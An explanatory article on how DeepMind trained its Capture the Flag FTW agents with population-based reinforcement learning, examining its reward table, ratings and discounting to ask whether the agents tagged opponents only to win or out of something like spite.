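# DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents: learned teamwork and the treatment of opponents

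## The game, the agents and the question about opponents

Capture the Flag is a team game in which each side tries to bring home the other side's flag without losing its own. In 2018 and 2019 DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Alphabet, used a video-game version to study whether agents could learn teamwork simply by playing. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. DeepMind called its agents For The Win, or FTW.

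Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues reported in a July 2018 preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, that FTW agents had a higher win rate than strong human players on maps neither side had seen. The peer-reviewed version, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Science* in May 2019.

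The agents learned to play alongside partners they had never met. They also learned to hit opponents quickly and accurately with a gadget that sends the player it hits back to base. It is less obvious whether they hit opponents only because it helped them win.

### The rules

The game runs inside Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999 in which each player sees the arena through their character's eyes. DeepMind's modified version looks less violent but keeps the core mechanics. The agents trained in two-against-two games. Each game lasts five minutes, and the team with more flag captures wins.

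To make a capture, a player runs to the opposing base, picks up the flag by touching it, carries it home and runs into their own team's flag. The capture counts only if that flag is standing in its base. If an opponent has taken it, or it is lying somewhere else on the map, the carrier cannot score yet. QuakeWorld.nu's *Capture the Flag*, a wiki page about an older Quake game with the same rule, explains that the carrier must then stay alive with the enemy flag until the home flag comes back. If both teams hold each other's flags, neither can score until one of the flags is returned.

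Every player can tag opponents with a disc gadget, the equivalent of the railgun in the original game. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying on the spot and, after a delay, respawns at their own base. The team that owns the flag must then touch it first to send it straight home. If an opponent reaches it first, they can pick it up and carry on towards a capture.

Players also have a shield, so a single hit does not always remove them, and Jaderberg and colleagues counted hits that forced a respawn separately from hits that did not. For most purposes, though, a tag can be thought of as sending a player back to base.

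A player who is tagged without a flag loses time and position. This should usually help the tagger's team, since the other team has one fewer player to attack or defend for a few seconds. But players respawn in their own base, next to their flag, so tagging an opponent far from that opponent's base may put a defender back where the other team needs one.

### Maps, pixels and buttons

Each game takes place on a randomly chosen indoor or outdoor map. The indoor maps are flat mazes of rooms and corridors on a grid of 13 by 13 or 17 by 17 cells. The generating program places rooms of random size, fills the gaps with maze corridors and removes the dead ends. It then joins half of the result to a copy rotated 180 degrees, so that both teams face the same layout, and rotates the whole map at random so that agents can't use the sky to tell direction. The outdoor maps are hilly, with rocks and cacti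 as obstacles and the two bases in opposite quadrants. DeepMind generated 1,000 outdoor maps and held back 10 for evaluation.

This variety was meant to make memorising useless. A good route to one flag would not have helped an agent in the next game, so it had to learn how to find flags in general. Habits it learned for dealing with other players would not have carried over either if they depended on a particular corner or doorway.

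Each agent receives a colour image of the game from its own character's viewpoint. The image is 84 by 84 pixels, far coarser than what a human player sees, and includes some status information about the agent's team, its shield and the flags. The agent receives 15 images a second and responds to each with one action, which the game repeats four times before the next decision. It therefore makes 4,500 decisions in a five-minute game.

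Each action combines six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Turn left or right | 5 (a small or large turn either way, or none) |
| Look up or down | 3 |
| Step sideways | 3 |
| Move forwards or backwards | 3 |
| Tag | 2 |
| Jump | 2 |

The agent's action components combine into 540 composite actions, half of which include firing the disc gadget. The interface doesn't mark opponents as targets or indicate when firing makes sense. The agent has to work out from pixels that some of the moving shapes are opponents and that hitting them has consequences.

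The agents cannot send each other messages, and no central controller directs a team. IEEE Spectrum's report on the Science paper noted that an agent has no way of knowing what the others are seeing. Two FTW agents on the same team can coordinate only by observing each other's actions and relying on what they have learned to expect of a partner.

### Learning from reward

DeepMind trained the agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, collects a numerical reward when certain things happen, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* explains that an agent trying to maximise its rewards can arrive at complex long-term strategies.

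An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In an FTW agent, the policy is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, which at first chooses actions more or less at random. Training adjusts the numbers so that actions that tended to precede reward become more likely. Nobody programs in rules such as "defend the base" or "tag the carrier", so if an agent does these things, it is because similar behaviour led to reward during training.

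Rewards that come sooner count for more. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, the quantity that learning tries to maximise is the average, over many games, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one. Jaderberg and colleagues set it to 0.99. That sounds patient, but at 15 steps a second it is not. A reward loses half its weight in about 4.6 seconds, and after half a minute roughly 1 per cent of it is left. Seen from the first moment of a game, a reward that arrives at the final whistle has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is nothing at all for practical purposes.

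This matters because DeepMind wanted the agents to win, and the result comes only at the end of a game. The preprint's comparison agents, which received a single reward for the result of each game, learned nothing. The preprint attributes this to how sparse and delayed the reward was. An agent took thousands of actions and then received one number, with no indication of which actions deserved the credit. The FTW agents instead learned from an internal reward built from 13 kinds of game event, such as captures and tags. During a game, they therefore learned from events a few seconds away, and a separate layer of training was meant to ensure that those events were ones that led to wins.

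Other players make Capture the Flag harder to learn. Teammates and opponents are learning too, so a tactic that worked earlier in training may fail once they have changed. A common way to supply opponents is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of its own policy. Self-play has worked well in some games, but Jaderberg and colleagues considered it prone to instability and trained a varied population of agents together instead.

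The preprint also states formally that an agent's policy should maximise the probability that its team wins, whoever its teammates and opponents are. A win counts as one and a loss as zero, with ties broken at random. The formula does not include the winning margin or the number of tags, so what happens to the opponents matters only so far as it affects who wins.

### Three kinds of motive

The formula describes what DeepMind wanted. The agents learned from a different signal, and a trained network's behavior can differ from both, so the formula alone doesn't answer the question about opponents.

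Behaviour is objective-directed if an agent would stop it once it no longer helped the team to win, and opponent-directed if the agent would continue it against opponents even where it did not help. Both definitions depend on what an agent would do if the circumstances changed, so using them does not require deciding whether a neural network has feelings about anyone.

Suppose an opponent is carrying the agent's flag and has nearly reached home, while the agent's teammate waits in their own base with the opposing flag, unable to score. The agent tags the carrier, who drops the flag. The agent then touches the flag to return it to base, and the teammate completes the capture. Both the return and the capture depended on the tag. An agent that cared only about winning and an agent that went after opponents at every opportunity would both have made this tag, so it can't be used to distinguish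 them.

Now suppose the agent's team is six captures ahead with three seconds left, both flags are at their bases, and an opponent runs past. Tagging the opponent cannot change the result. If the agent fires anyway, the goal of winning does not explain why, at least not directly.

Even this case is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, firing has no downside. An agent that cares only about winning has no reason to tag here, but it has no reason to refrain either, and a habit formed when tagging mattered could easily carry over. A better test would put the agent at a disadvantage for tagging, for example by having the opponent run off in a direction that draws the agent away from a flag it should be guarding. Second, the agent may not know that the game is decided. The preprint describes on-screen status information about team, shield and flags, but does not mention the time remaining.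 An agent that cannot tell whether the game is decided will keep tagging, which shows only that it lacks that information.

Spite is a narrower idea. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), a report on reducing the risk of destructive conflict involving AI systems, defines it as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake. The Center gives three examples: a general wish to frustrate others, vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong, and hostility to members of a particular group. It distinguishes vengefulness from punishment for instrumental reasons, such as deterrence. It also names competition between agents as one training condition that might favour spite.

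Opponent-directed behaviour is spiteful only if it responds to the opponent's goals. Suppose an agent was rewarded for tags throughout its training and now tags whenever it can, even when tagging isn't useful. This is opponent-directed by the definition above, but the agent may simply be pursuing tags, with the opponent's setback as a side effect. The difference would show if the rules changed so that tagged players benefited, say by receiving a bonus for every trip back to base. A spiteful agent that understood the change would stop tagging, while one that was only pursuing tags would continue even though this now helped its opponents.

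The set-up of the training games is relevant to the third example, hostility to a group. For each game, DeepMind's system drew four agents from the population and assigned them at random to the red and blue teams. An agent therefore played for both colours, and its partner in one game could be its opponent in the next. A lasting grudge against red players, or against one particular agent, would have been a handicap as soon as the teams changed. Any hostility that formed would more plausibly be directed at whoever was on the other side in that game, which is also the kind of hostility that is hardest to distinguish from playing well.

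In the preprint, DeepMind's researchers studied how strong the agents were, which parts of the design made them strong, what their networks represented and how their behaviour changed over training. They did not set out to investigate the question about opponents, so the answer has to be inferred from those measurements. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), their own public account, explains that players can tag opponents "to gain tactical advantage". That is a fair description of what tagging is for in the game, but it is part of an explanation of the rules, not a finding about why the agents tagged. Neither the preprint nor its supplement reports the experiment that would test this directly, a game in which tagging could not help the team and the agents had every opportunity to learn this.

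## How the population of agents was trained

DeepMind trained 30 FTW agents at the same time. Each agent had its own network, internal reward and learning settings, and it learned only by playing with and against the other 29. DeepMind later evaluated the agents in games with human players and Quake III's scripted bots.

Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy during games. An outer level of training, called population-based training (PBT), adjusted the internal reward over many thousands of games. In PBT, weaker agents copied stronger ones and then slightly altered what they had copied. Only PBT depended on who won, so if an agent's internal reward gave too much reward for tagging opponents, only PBT could correct it.

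### The training loop

DeepMind called the program that runs a single game an arena, and kept 1,920 arenas running in parallel. Each one repeated the same steps:

1. The arena picks a map, either a new maze (with an even chance of the smaller or the larger grid) or one of the ready-made outdoor maps.
2. It picks one agent at random from the population, then three more, favouring agents of similar skill.
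3. It assigns the four agents at random to the red and blue teams, two to each.
4. The agents play, and after every 100 decisions, or about 6.7 seconds, the arena sends off a record of what each player observed, did and received.
5. The result of the game feeds into the agents' skill ratings, and the arena starts again.

Each record goes to that agent's learner, a separate process that updates the agent's network. Once the learner has 32 records, about three and a half minutes of play in total, it makes one small adjustment to the network. Games continue in the arenas in the meantime, so the records come from slightly outdated versions of the network. A correction called V-trace accounts for the difference.

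Each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards. Two teammates can therefore have quite different internal rewards, one mostly for captures and the other mostly for tags, and neither learns directly from the other's. Any teamwork has to come from each agent learning to play in a way that fits its partner because doing so increases its own reward.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained their agents for two billion steps, or roughly 450,000 games. This figure seems to be for each agent, which would amount to a little over four years of non-stop play. With 30 agents and four players in each game, the population would have played more than three million games.

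### What each level of training maximises

Write π for an agent's policy and ρₜ for the game points it receives at step t. The agent also has a table, w, that converts each kind of game event into an amount of internal reward, and a set of learning settings, φ, such as how large each adjustment to the network should be. The inner level of training looks for the policy that maximises

J_inner(π | w) = E[ w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + … ]

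The outer level looks for the table and settings that maximise

J_outer(w, φ) = E[ P(the agent's team wins) ]

E is the average over maps, the other players in the game and the actions everyone takes. The inner level changes the policy while w stays fixed. The outer level changes w and φ, and the inner level produces the policy from them.

An invented example shows how the two levels interact. Suppose an agent's table gives a reward of 2 for picking up the opposing flag and 0.5 for tagging an opponent who isn't carrying one. The agent is three seconds away from the flag when an opponent appears to one side, and it has time for only one. After discounting, the flag is worth about 1.27 and the tag 0.5, so the inner level pushes the agent towards the flag. If the reward for the tag were 2 instead, the tag would be worth more than the flag, and the inner level would push the agent towards the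 opponent, whether or not this helped the team to win.

J_inner would not correct the second agent, because none of the 13 game events is "my team won", so an FTW agent's network is never rewarded for winning itself. If the agent's team loses games because the agent tags too much, its rating falls, and PBT eventually replaces it with a copy of an agent whose reward table works better.

Jaderberg and colleagues write in DeepMind's public account that the agents learn from "a single reinforcement signal per match: whether their team won or not". This is slightly misleading. It is true of the outer level, but the inner level also uses game points, which depend on someone's choice of which Capture the Flag events to record. The *Science* article (Jaderberg et al., 2019) describes the same arrangement as the preprint, in which the agent learns how to convert game points into reward.

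### Choosing teammates and opponents

A game between a very strong team and a very weak one teaches neither side much, because the result is the same almost whatever they do. DeepMind therefore made close matches more likely. Once an arena has picked its first agent, it gives every other agent in the population a weight proportional to

exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²)

where P is the first agent's estimated chance of beating the other one and σ is 1/6. This is a bell curve centred on agents of equal skill. Relative to an equal, an agent's likelihood of selection falls off as follows:

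| First agent's chance of beating the candidate | Weight relative to an equal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.84 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.49 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.20 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.06 |

An agent that the first agent beats 70 per cent of the time is thus about half as likely to be picked for the match as an agent of equal skill. Mismatches still happen, but rarely.

The arena picked all four players before dividing them into teams, so an agent's partners, like its opponents, were usually about as good as itself. The tests with human partners, and with agents of a different design, were very different from these training matches.

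Each match split four players at random into two teams of two, so any two of them had a one in three chance of being teammates. Over training, an agent therefore played against any other member of the population about twice as often as with it. But all players came from the same population, so no agent was a permanent opponent of any other.

### Rating players who only play in teams

Matchmaking and PBT both need an estimate of how good each agent is. DeepMind used Elo ratings, which come from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Capture the Flag has no one-against-one results to work from, so Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If D is the blue team's total minus the red team's total, then

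P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The rating procedure looks for the set of ratings that makes the observed results most likely, counting a draw as half a win.

A team rated 147 points above its opponent has a 70 per cent chance of winning. When two copies of one agent play two copies of another, the difference between the agents counts twice, so a gap of about 74 points per player gives the same chance. If only one player is 74 points better and the others are equal, that player's team has about a 60 per cent chance.

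Adding up ratings is convenient, but it doesn't account for pairs of agents who play better together than their separate ratings suggest. A team of players rated 1,200 and 1,000 gets the same prediction as a team of two players rated 1,100, however well either pair works together. Teamwork still affects an agent's rating, because an agent that makes its partners more effective wins more often. But this effect is averaged over many partners, which would favour agents that play well with most partners over agents that play well with only one.

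PBT also uses the ratings to estimate how two copies of agent A would do against two copies of agent B. Training doesn't normally stage such games, because the arenas always pick four different members of the population. Two members may be nearly identical just after one has copied the other, but otherwise the estimate relies on the additive assumption. An agent that always defends might be an excellent partner for attackers but hopeless alongside its own copy, and the estimate would not reflect this.

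A more general weakness of Elo is that it puts every agent on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent can also get an inflated rating if the pool fills with copies of an opponent it happens to beat. Since PBT produces copies, this could happen here, although the constant mixing of teams and the continued learning after each copy should both make it less likely.

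### Population-based training

From time to time, the training system compares each agent with another picked from the population. If one is clearly weaker, the system replaces its network, internal reward table and learning settings with copies of the stronger agent's. To try out small changes, the system then gives each copied value a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. The agent plays at least 1,000 games before the system may alter its settings again, which gives the network time to adapt to the new ones.

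How much weaker an agent has to be before it copies another is uncertain. The preprint gives the condition for copying as an estimated chance of winning of "less than 70%". But at least one agent in any pair has a chance below 70 per cent, so this rule, taken literally, would trigger a copy at every comparison. The more sensible reading is that copying takes place when the stronger agent's chance is at least 70 per cent, which corresponds to the gap of 74 points per player above. The literal rule would make the population uniform much faster than this one.

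The changes are modest. With 13 entries in the reward table and a 5 per cent chance of changing each one, about half of all copies would leave the table as it was. Doubling an entry takes four increases in a row, and three decreases roughly halve it. Because of the pause of 1,000 games, an agent could go through at most about 450 rounds of change during training. However, each agent started with a reward table and learning settings sampled at random, so PBT partly selected among these starting points.

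Population-based training searches for a good reward table during a single training run, because an agent that copies another continues learning from the point the other had reached. This takes less computation than training a new agent from scratch for every candidate table and seeing which one wins the most games.

PBT copies an agent's network, reward table and settings together, and selects agents by how often they win. A reward for tagging that makes no difference to winning can therefore spread through the population because the agent that has it wins for other reasons. Biologists call this hitchhiking when it happens to genes. On its own, a particular reward in a successful agent's table is fairly weak evidence that the reward helps the agent win. The evidence is stronger if the reward's value keeps moving in the same direction over many rounds of copying.

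An agent's behaviour can also reflect reward tables other than its current one. Most of its network's training may have taken place in other agents, whose tables had different values, and habits learned then persist until further learning removes them.

### The network inside the agent

An FTW agent first processes each frame with a convolutional network, a standard design for images, which reduces the frame to a list of numbers. These numbers go into a pair of recurrent networks. A recurrent network receives its own previous state as an input at each step, so it can retain information from earlier frames, such as that an opponent ran past a few seconds ago and is now out of view.

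The temporal hierarchy consists of two recurrent networks. One updates at every step, and the other updates once every τ steps, where τ starts between 5 and 20 and PBT adjusts it from there. Even the slower network therefore updates at least once every 1.3 seconds or so.

The two networks are linked through a set of numbers, z, from which the agent works out its next action. Each time the slow network updates, it makes a prediction, P, about what z will be until its next update. The fast network takes in the newest observations and produces its own version, Q. Training then maximises

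E[R] − D(Q ‖ P)

where R is the discounted internal reward and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the actual training each part has an adjustable weight. The second term is a penalty for departing from the slow network's prediction. The fast network can still react to a surprise, such as an opponent coming round a corner, but only pays its way if the reaction brings in enough reward. The intended effect is that the agent follows through on a course of action without changing its mind 15 times a second. Jaderberg and colleagues tried more than two layers and found that it made little difference.

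The two networks also share an external memory that they can write to and later read from. It lets an agent recall something from much earlier in the game, such as where it found the entrance to a base.

The fast network's inputs include the agent's previous action and previous reward. The agent gets no direct list of game events, but if its reward table assigns a reward to tags, the network receives that reward as a number one step after a successful tag. The network is also trained to predict reward from three recent observations. This favors representations of whatever tends to come before a reward, which may well include an opponent in range. Such training would therefore produce a network that keeps close track of opponents even if they mattered to the agent only as a source of reward for tags.

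DeepMind gave the agents no dedicated component for modelling other players, so any representation of what teammates or opponents want or are about to do has to develop inside their general-purpose networks.

### The comparison agents

DeepMind also trained ablated agents, which lacked one or more components, to find out which parts of the design mattered.

| Agent | Other players in training | Reward | Recurrent network |
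|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | One speed |
| Self-play with default points | Copies of itself | Quake III's standard scoring | One speed |
| PBT with default points | The population | Quake III's standard scoring | One speed |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | The population | Internal reward adjusted by PBT | One speed |
| FTW | The population | Internal reward adjusted by PBT | Two speeds, with external memory |

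All of them include two auxiliary tasks from UNREAL, an earlier DeepMind agent. One is the reward prediction just described, and the other is pixel control, in which the network learns how its actions change parts of the image. Jaderberg and colleagues regarded UNREAL, trained through self-play and rewarded for the match result, as the best existing method and used it as their simplest baseline.

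Some rows of the table differ from the row above in more than one way. Moving from self-play to PBT gives an agent varied partners and opponents and also lets PBT tune the learning settings, so either change could explain a stronger agent. The last step probably adds both the temporal hierarchy and the external memory. In the preprint, the agent without the hierarchy has an ordinary recurrent network, and the memory is described as an addition to the two-speed version.

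The most useful comparison for the question about opponents is between PBT with default points and FTW without temporal hierarchy. Both agents train in a population and have the same kind of network, but their rewards differ. Quake III's designers fixed the point values for the first agent, while PBT adjusted them towards winning for the second. If the two agents treat opponents differently, the reward is the first explanation to check.

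### Limits of the method

Jaderberg and colleagues describe population-based training with many agents as part of the foundation of AlphaStar, DeepMind's later agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. They also acknowledged the method's weaknesses in the preprint.

The DeepMind researchers name keeping the population diverse as one problem. Every time a weaker agent copies a stronger one, a near-duplicate replaces a distinct way of playing. The two agents grow different again as they learn from different games, but if copying outpaces this, the 30 agents come to resemble each other and training drifts back towards self-play, which the population was supposed to avoid. Each agent would also learn about a narrower range of players. For example, an agent that has only met opponents who rush for the flag has had no chance to learn when an opponent is safe to ignore.

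*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a remedy called Diversity via Determinants. A common way to encourage variety is to reward the distance between each pair of agents. This can fail because a population split into two groups of identical agents can still have a large average distance between its members. Diversity via Determinants instead represents each agent's behaviour as a vector and measures the volume that the whole population spans. If two vectors are the same, the volume is zero, however far away the others are. The method also adjusts the weight given to diversity during training. The paper reports better exploration, with no loss of performance on tasks where extra exploration was unnecessary. Its experiments did not include retraining the FTW agents, so it remains open whether a more varied population would have treated opponents differently.

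Jaderberg and colleagues also call PBT's selection greedy. It favours the agents that are winning now, so a reward table that would produce a better player after another 50,000 games may disappear before then. The pause of 1,000 games, about 0.2 per cent of the training run, gives each new table only some protection. Greedy selection could increase or decrease tagging. A high reward for tags might spread early because it quickly teaches a clumsy agent to win fights, and then stay high because lowering it brings no immediate gain. A table that rewards patient defence might instead be dropped before the agent has learned to defend.

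The last limitation DeepMind's researchers mention is in the inner level of training. When an agent receives a reward, the learning method must estimate which earlier actions led to it, and these estimates vary a lot from one batch of games to the next. Actions that are rewarded immediately, such as tagging an opponent, are easier to credit than actions that are rewarded 20 seconds later, such as staying near the base in case an opponent comes. An agent could therefore learn tagging sooner and more reliably than guarding, even if its reward table values the two equally.

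## The internal reward and what it paid for

How readily an FTW agent learned to tag depended partly on the amounts in its reward table. The table has 13 entries, one for each kind of event that earns game points. In the preprint's supplement, Jaderberg and colleagues list each event's preset sign, which determines whether it counts for or against the agent, and the points Quake III awards for it by default. Some comparison agents learned from these default points, shown in the last column below. The FTW agents started with the preset signs and developed their own amounts.

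| Event | Whom it concerns | Flag involved? | Preset sign | Default points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | Agent | Yes | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up the flag | Agent | Yes | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its team's flag | Agent | Yes | + | 1 |
| The teammate captures the flag | Teammate | Yes | + | 5 |
| The teammate picks up the flag | Teammate | Yes | + | 0 |
| The teammate returns the team's flag | Teammate | Yes | + | 0 |
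| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | Agent and opponent | Yes | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | Agent and opponent | No | + | 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent, who has the flag | Agent and opponent | Yes | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent, who has no flag | Agent and opponent | No | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | Opponents | Yes | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | Opponents | Yes | − | 0 |
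| The opponents return their flag | Opponents | Yes | − | 0 |

Eleven of the 13 events involve a flag. In the other two, the agent tags a player who isn't carrying a flag, or is tagged while not carrying one itself. The first of these is the most interesting entry in the table for the question about opponents, because it is the only one that rewards the agent for something with no immediate effect on any flag.

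The table lists a reward for an agent's own tags but none for a teammate's, though it has entries for a teammate's captures, pick-ups and returns. The reward was therefore for tagging, not for having opponents sent back to base. A player who wanted opponents to suffer setbacks would welcome a teammate's tag as much as their own. If this reward gave the agents any motive of its own, it was more likely a taste for tagging than spite.

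A designer who cared only about winning would include the three penalties for the opponents' successes with flags, because one team's captures directly reduce the other's chance of winning. These penalties do come closer to a reward for frustrating the opponents, since the agent does better whenever they fail.

Each entry is also a single number that doesn't change with the situation. Tagging a player without a flag brings the same internal reward at 0–0 in the first second as it does at 6–0 with three seconds left. An agent that maximised this reward exactly would keep tagging opponents even when it no longer helped the team, so its behaviour would be opponent-directed by the earlier definition. However, a trained network may not come to pursue the things it was rewarded for.

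### Default points and winning

Quake III's default points include no penalties, so an agent trained on them loses no points when opponents score or tag it. These events hurt the agent only indirectly, because it can't capture while its own flag is away and has to start again from base after a tag.

This makes the default points a rather poor stand-in for winning. If an agent makes three of its team's five captures in a 6–5 loss, it earns 18 points for its own captures and 10 for its teammate's, before counting anything else. If it wins 1–0 by picking up the flag once and bringing it home, it earns 7. An agent that maximised default points would prefer an open game with many captures on both sides to a careful win.

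The FTW agents' reward included five penalties that the default points lack. This affects the comparison between PBT with default points and FTW without temporal hierarchy, the two agents that differ only in their reward. Their rewards differ both in how much a tag is worth and in whether the agent loses anything when opponents score. If the FTW version defended or tagged more, the penalties could be responsible.

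The penalties give an FTW agent a second reason to tag. An opponent who gets close may tag the agent first, and the agent then loses reward whether or not it has a flag. Tagging the opponent removes that threat, so an agent could learn to fire at nearby opponents even if its reward table assigned almost no value to the tag itself.

### What selection could and could not change

At the start of training, DeepMind set each FTW agent's entries according to

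w(i) = ε · p(i)

where p(i) is the preset sign of event i, either +1 or −1, and ε is a random number between 0.1 and 10. The distribution is log-uniform, which means that ε is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10.

The supplement says that the table was sampled independently for each agent, but the formula doesn't specify whether each event gets its own ε. If one draw covers the whole table, each agent's initial reward for tagging a player without a flag equals its reward for a capture, and agents differ only in the overall scale of their rewards. If each event has its own draw, about half the agents start with a bigger reward for such a tag than for a capture. For roughly one agent in eight, or about four in the population of 30, the tag reward would be more than ten times as big. Some agents would therefore start out rewarded mostly for tagging, while others would get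 almost no reward for it.

Separate draws seem more likely, because the preprint describes one agent as having a large weight on picking up the flag early in training, though early rounds of PBT could also have produced that weight. Either way, the population as a whole began with no built-in preference for captures over tags, whereas the default points make one capture worth six tags on players without a flag.

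PBT then changed the entries by 20 per cent at a time. After a increases and b decreases, an entry stands at

w(i) × 1.2ᵃ × 0.8ᵇ

Both factors are positive, so the entry can't reach zero or change sign during training, and a reward for tagging can't become a penalty. Ten decreases in a row would bring the entry down to about 11 per cent of its starting value, at which point it might hardly matter.

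DeepMind's researchers decided in advance that agents would be rewarded for tagging an opponent and penalized for being tagged. Selection for winning set only the sizes of the reward and the penalty. Because the agents could not have come to treat tagging as bad, only the size of the reward, not its positive sign, could be evidence that they discovered tagging to be useful.

The fixed sign may have made little difference to how well the agents played. Tagging an opponent probably helps on average, even though it sometimes puts a defender back next to their flag. An agent with a positive reward for tags can still learn to ignore an opponent if chasing them would mean missing a bigger reward elsewhere. The sign matters more for how to describe the result, because both the single win-or-lose signal in DeepMind's public account and the "single bits of feedback about game outcomes" in the preprint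 leave out the designers' part. People chose 13 events and whether to reward or penalize each one, and training then adjusted the size of each reward based on game results.

The preprint also says that adapting the table removes "the need for manual reward shaping". Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would otherwise reach too rarely to learn from. The claim is fair for the reward amounts, which nobody at DeepMind had to tune by hand. But choosing which events count, and whether each is good or bad, is a coarser form of manual reward shaping.

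### How the amounts changed

Jaderberg and colleagues show how three of the 13 weights changed over the 450,000 games of training. The weight on picking up the opposing flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled.

A natural explanation is that a beginner has to learn to find and touch the flag before it can capture it, so a large reward for pick-ups is useful at first. Once every agent can do this, opponents are a threat too, and stopping them has more influence on who wins. Agents also defended their home base more often towards the end of training, in line with the larger penalty for conceding.

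The rise in the tagging reward is harder to interpret as evidence of how the agents treated opponents, though, because the figure's description refers only to "tagging an opponent". That could mean tagging a flag carrier or tagging a player without a flag, which the agent registered as separate events. If the reward was for tagging a carrier, its rise, like the rise in the penalty for conceding, gave the agents more reason to prevent captures, since tagging the carrier is the most direct way to do so. If it was for tagging players without a flag, the agents were getting more reward for fighting itself.

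The weights are also described as "relative" magnitudes, without an explanation of what they are relative to. If they are shares of a total, a share can rise while the underlying weight stays the same. For example, a hypothetical agent might have a weight of 6 for picking up the flag, 1 for a tag and 1 for the opponents' captures (as a penalty). The tag and the penalty each have an eighth of the total. If only the pick-up weight changes, falling to 2, they each have a quarter. Both shares have doubled, as the two figures do in the preprint, although neither weight has changed.

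An agent's best policy depends on the ratios between its rewards, not on their absolute size, so a change of this kind would still make tags more important relative to pick-ups. But it would not show that selection had been pushing the reward for tags upwards.

Chance is another possible explanation. Each entry had a 5 per cent chance of changing at each copy, so over 450 rounds, roughly the maximum, it would change about 22 times along one line of descent. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the entry had no effect on winning, it would still have roughly a one in ten chance of ending up at twice its starting value or more. In a table of 13 entries, one might well double by chance. With only 100 rounds, the chance for each entry drops to around 3 per cent, and the preprint doesn't report the number of rounds.

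The larger penalty for conceding has some support from another game. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), DeepMind trained agents to play simulated football, and PBT also adjusted their rewards. The penalty for conceding a goal first fell towards zero across the population, then rose again near the end of training. A plausible reason is that a beginner can do little to stop a goal, so it learns nothing from the penalty until it has learned to defend. Agents in two separate projects thus came to give conceding more weight as they improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that part of the FTW result. The increased reward for tagging has no such support.

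The published record omits the other ten weights, including the one for the agent's own captures, so the figure can't show whether a trained agent valued a capture as much as ten tags or two. Even that ratio would not show which events mattered most in practice, because some are much more common than others. An agent that makes 30 tags at 1 point each and five captures at 6 points each earns as much from tags as from captures.

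### Why a tag might need a reward of its own

Although the agents are selected only for winning, they need a reward for tags because they discount future rewards steeply. If a tag leads to a capture, the agent also gets the reward for the capture, but the discounted value of that reward is too small to reinforce the tag.

Suppose an agent with default points is carrying the opposing flag and needs 20 seconds to bring it home. An opponent without a flag is in its sights. At 15 steps a second, the capture is 300 steps away, so its present value is

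6 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29

The tag is worth 1 right away. An agent that maximised discounted default points would take the tag even if that meant giving up the capture.

| Time until the capture | Present value of a capture worth 6 |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 6.0 |
| 5 seconds | 2.8 |
| 10 seconds | 1.3 |
| 15 seconds | 0.63 |
| 20 seconds | 0.29 |
| 30 seconds | 0.07 |

A capture is worth more than immediately tagging a player without a flag only if the capture is less than about 12 seconds away. For tagging a flag carrier, which earns 2 points, the limit is about 7 seconds.

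In a real game the agent seldom has to give up a capture to make a tag, because it can fire while running or stop briefly to aim. A two-second delay would reduce the present value of the capture from 0.29 to 0.22, a loss of less than 0.08 against a reward of 1 for the tag. The agent would gain much more reward than it lost, but the delay may hurt the team if it gives a defender time to catch up.

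The FTW agents could develop different reward amounts, but they had the same discount factor. A capture 30 seconds away would need about 92 times the weight of an immediate tag to outweigh it, which is close to the largest ratio the starting range allows between two weights. Rewards for intermediate steps reduce this problem, because an agent rewarded for picking up the flag can learn that walking to the opposing base is useful without waiting for a capture.

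Discounting also reduces the value of tags when their benefit comes later. Suppose that tagging a defender now increases the chance of a capture 20 seconds later by 20 percentage points. Without discounting, the tag would be worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. With discounting, it is worth about 0.06, so an agent with no separate reward for tags would have almost no incentive to make one.

It would also have trouble learning that the tag helped. A capture 20 seconds after the tag falls outside the 100-step record the learner uses, so the tag gets credit for it only through the network's estimate of future rewards. That estimate has to reflect that a missing defender makes a capture slightly more likely, even though many other things also affect the chance of a capture.

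A direct reward for the tag avoids both difficulties. In the example, discounting removes about 1.14 of the tag's value, and a reward of about that size would restore it. (The default reward of 1 is close to this only by coincidence, since the example is invented.) PBT selects for winning over whole games, so it can favour agents whose reward tables make up for the value that discounting removes. Selection for winning alone could therefore produce a substantial reward for tagging, or one that grows as agents get better at turning tags into captures.

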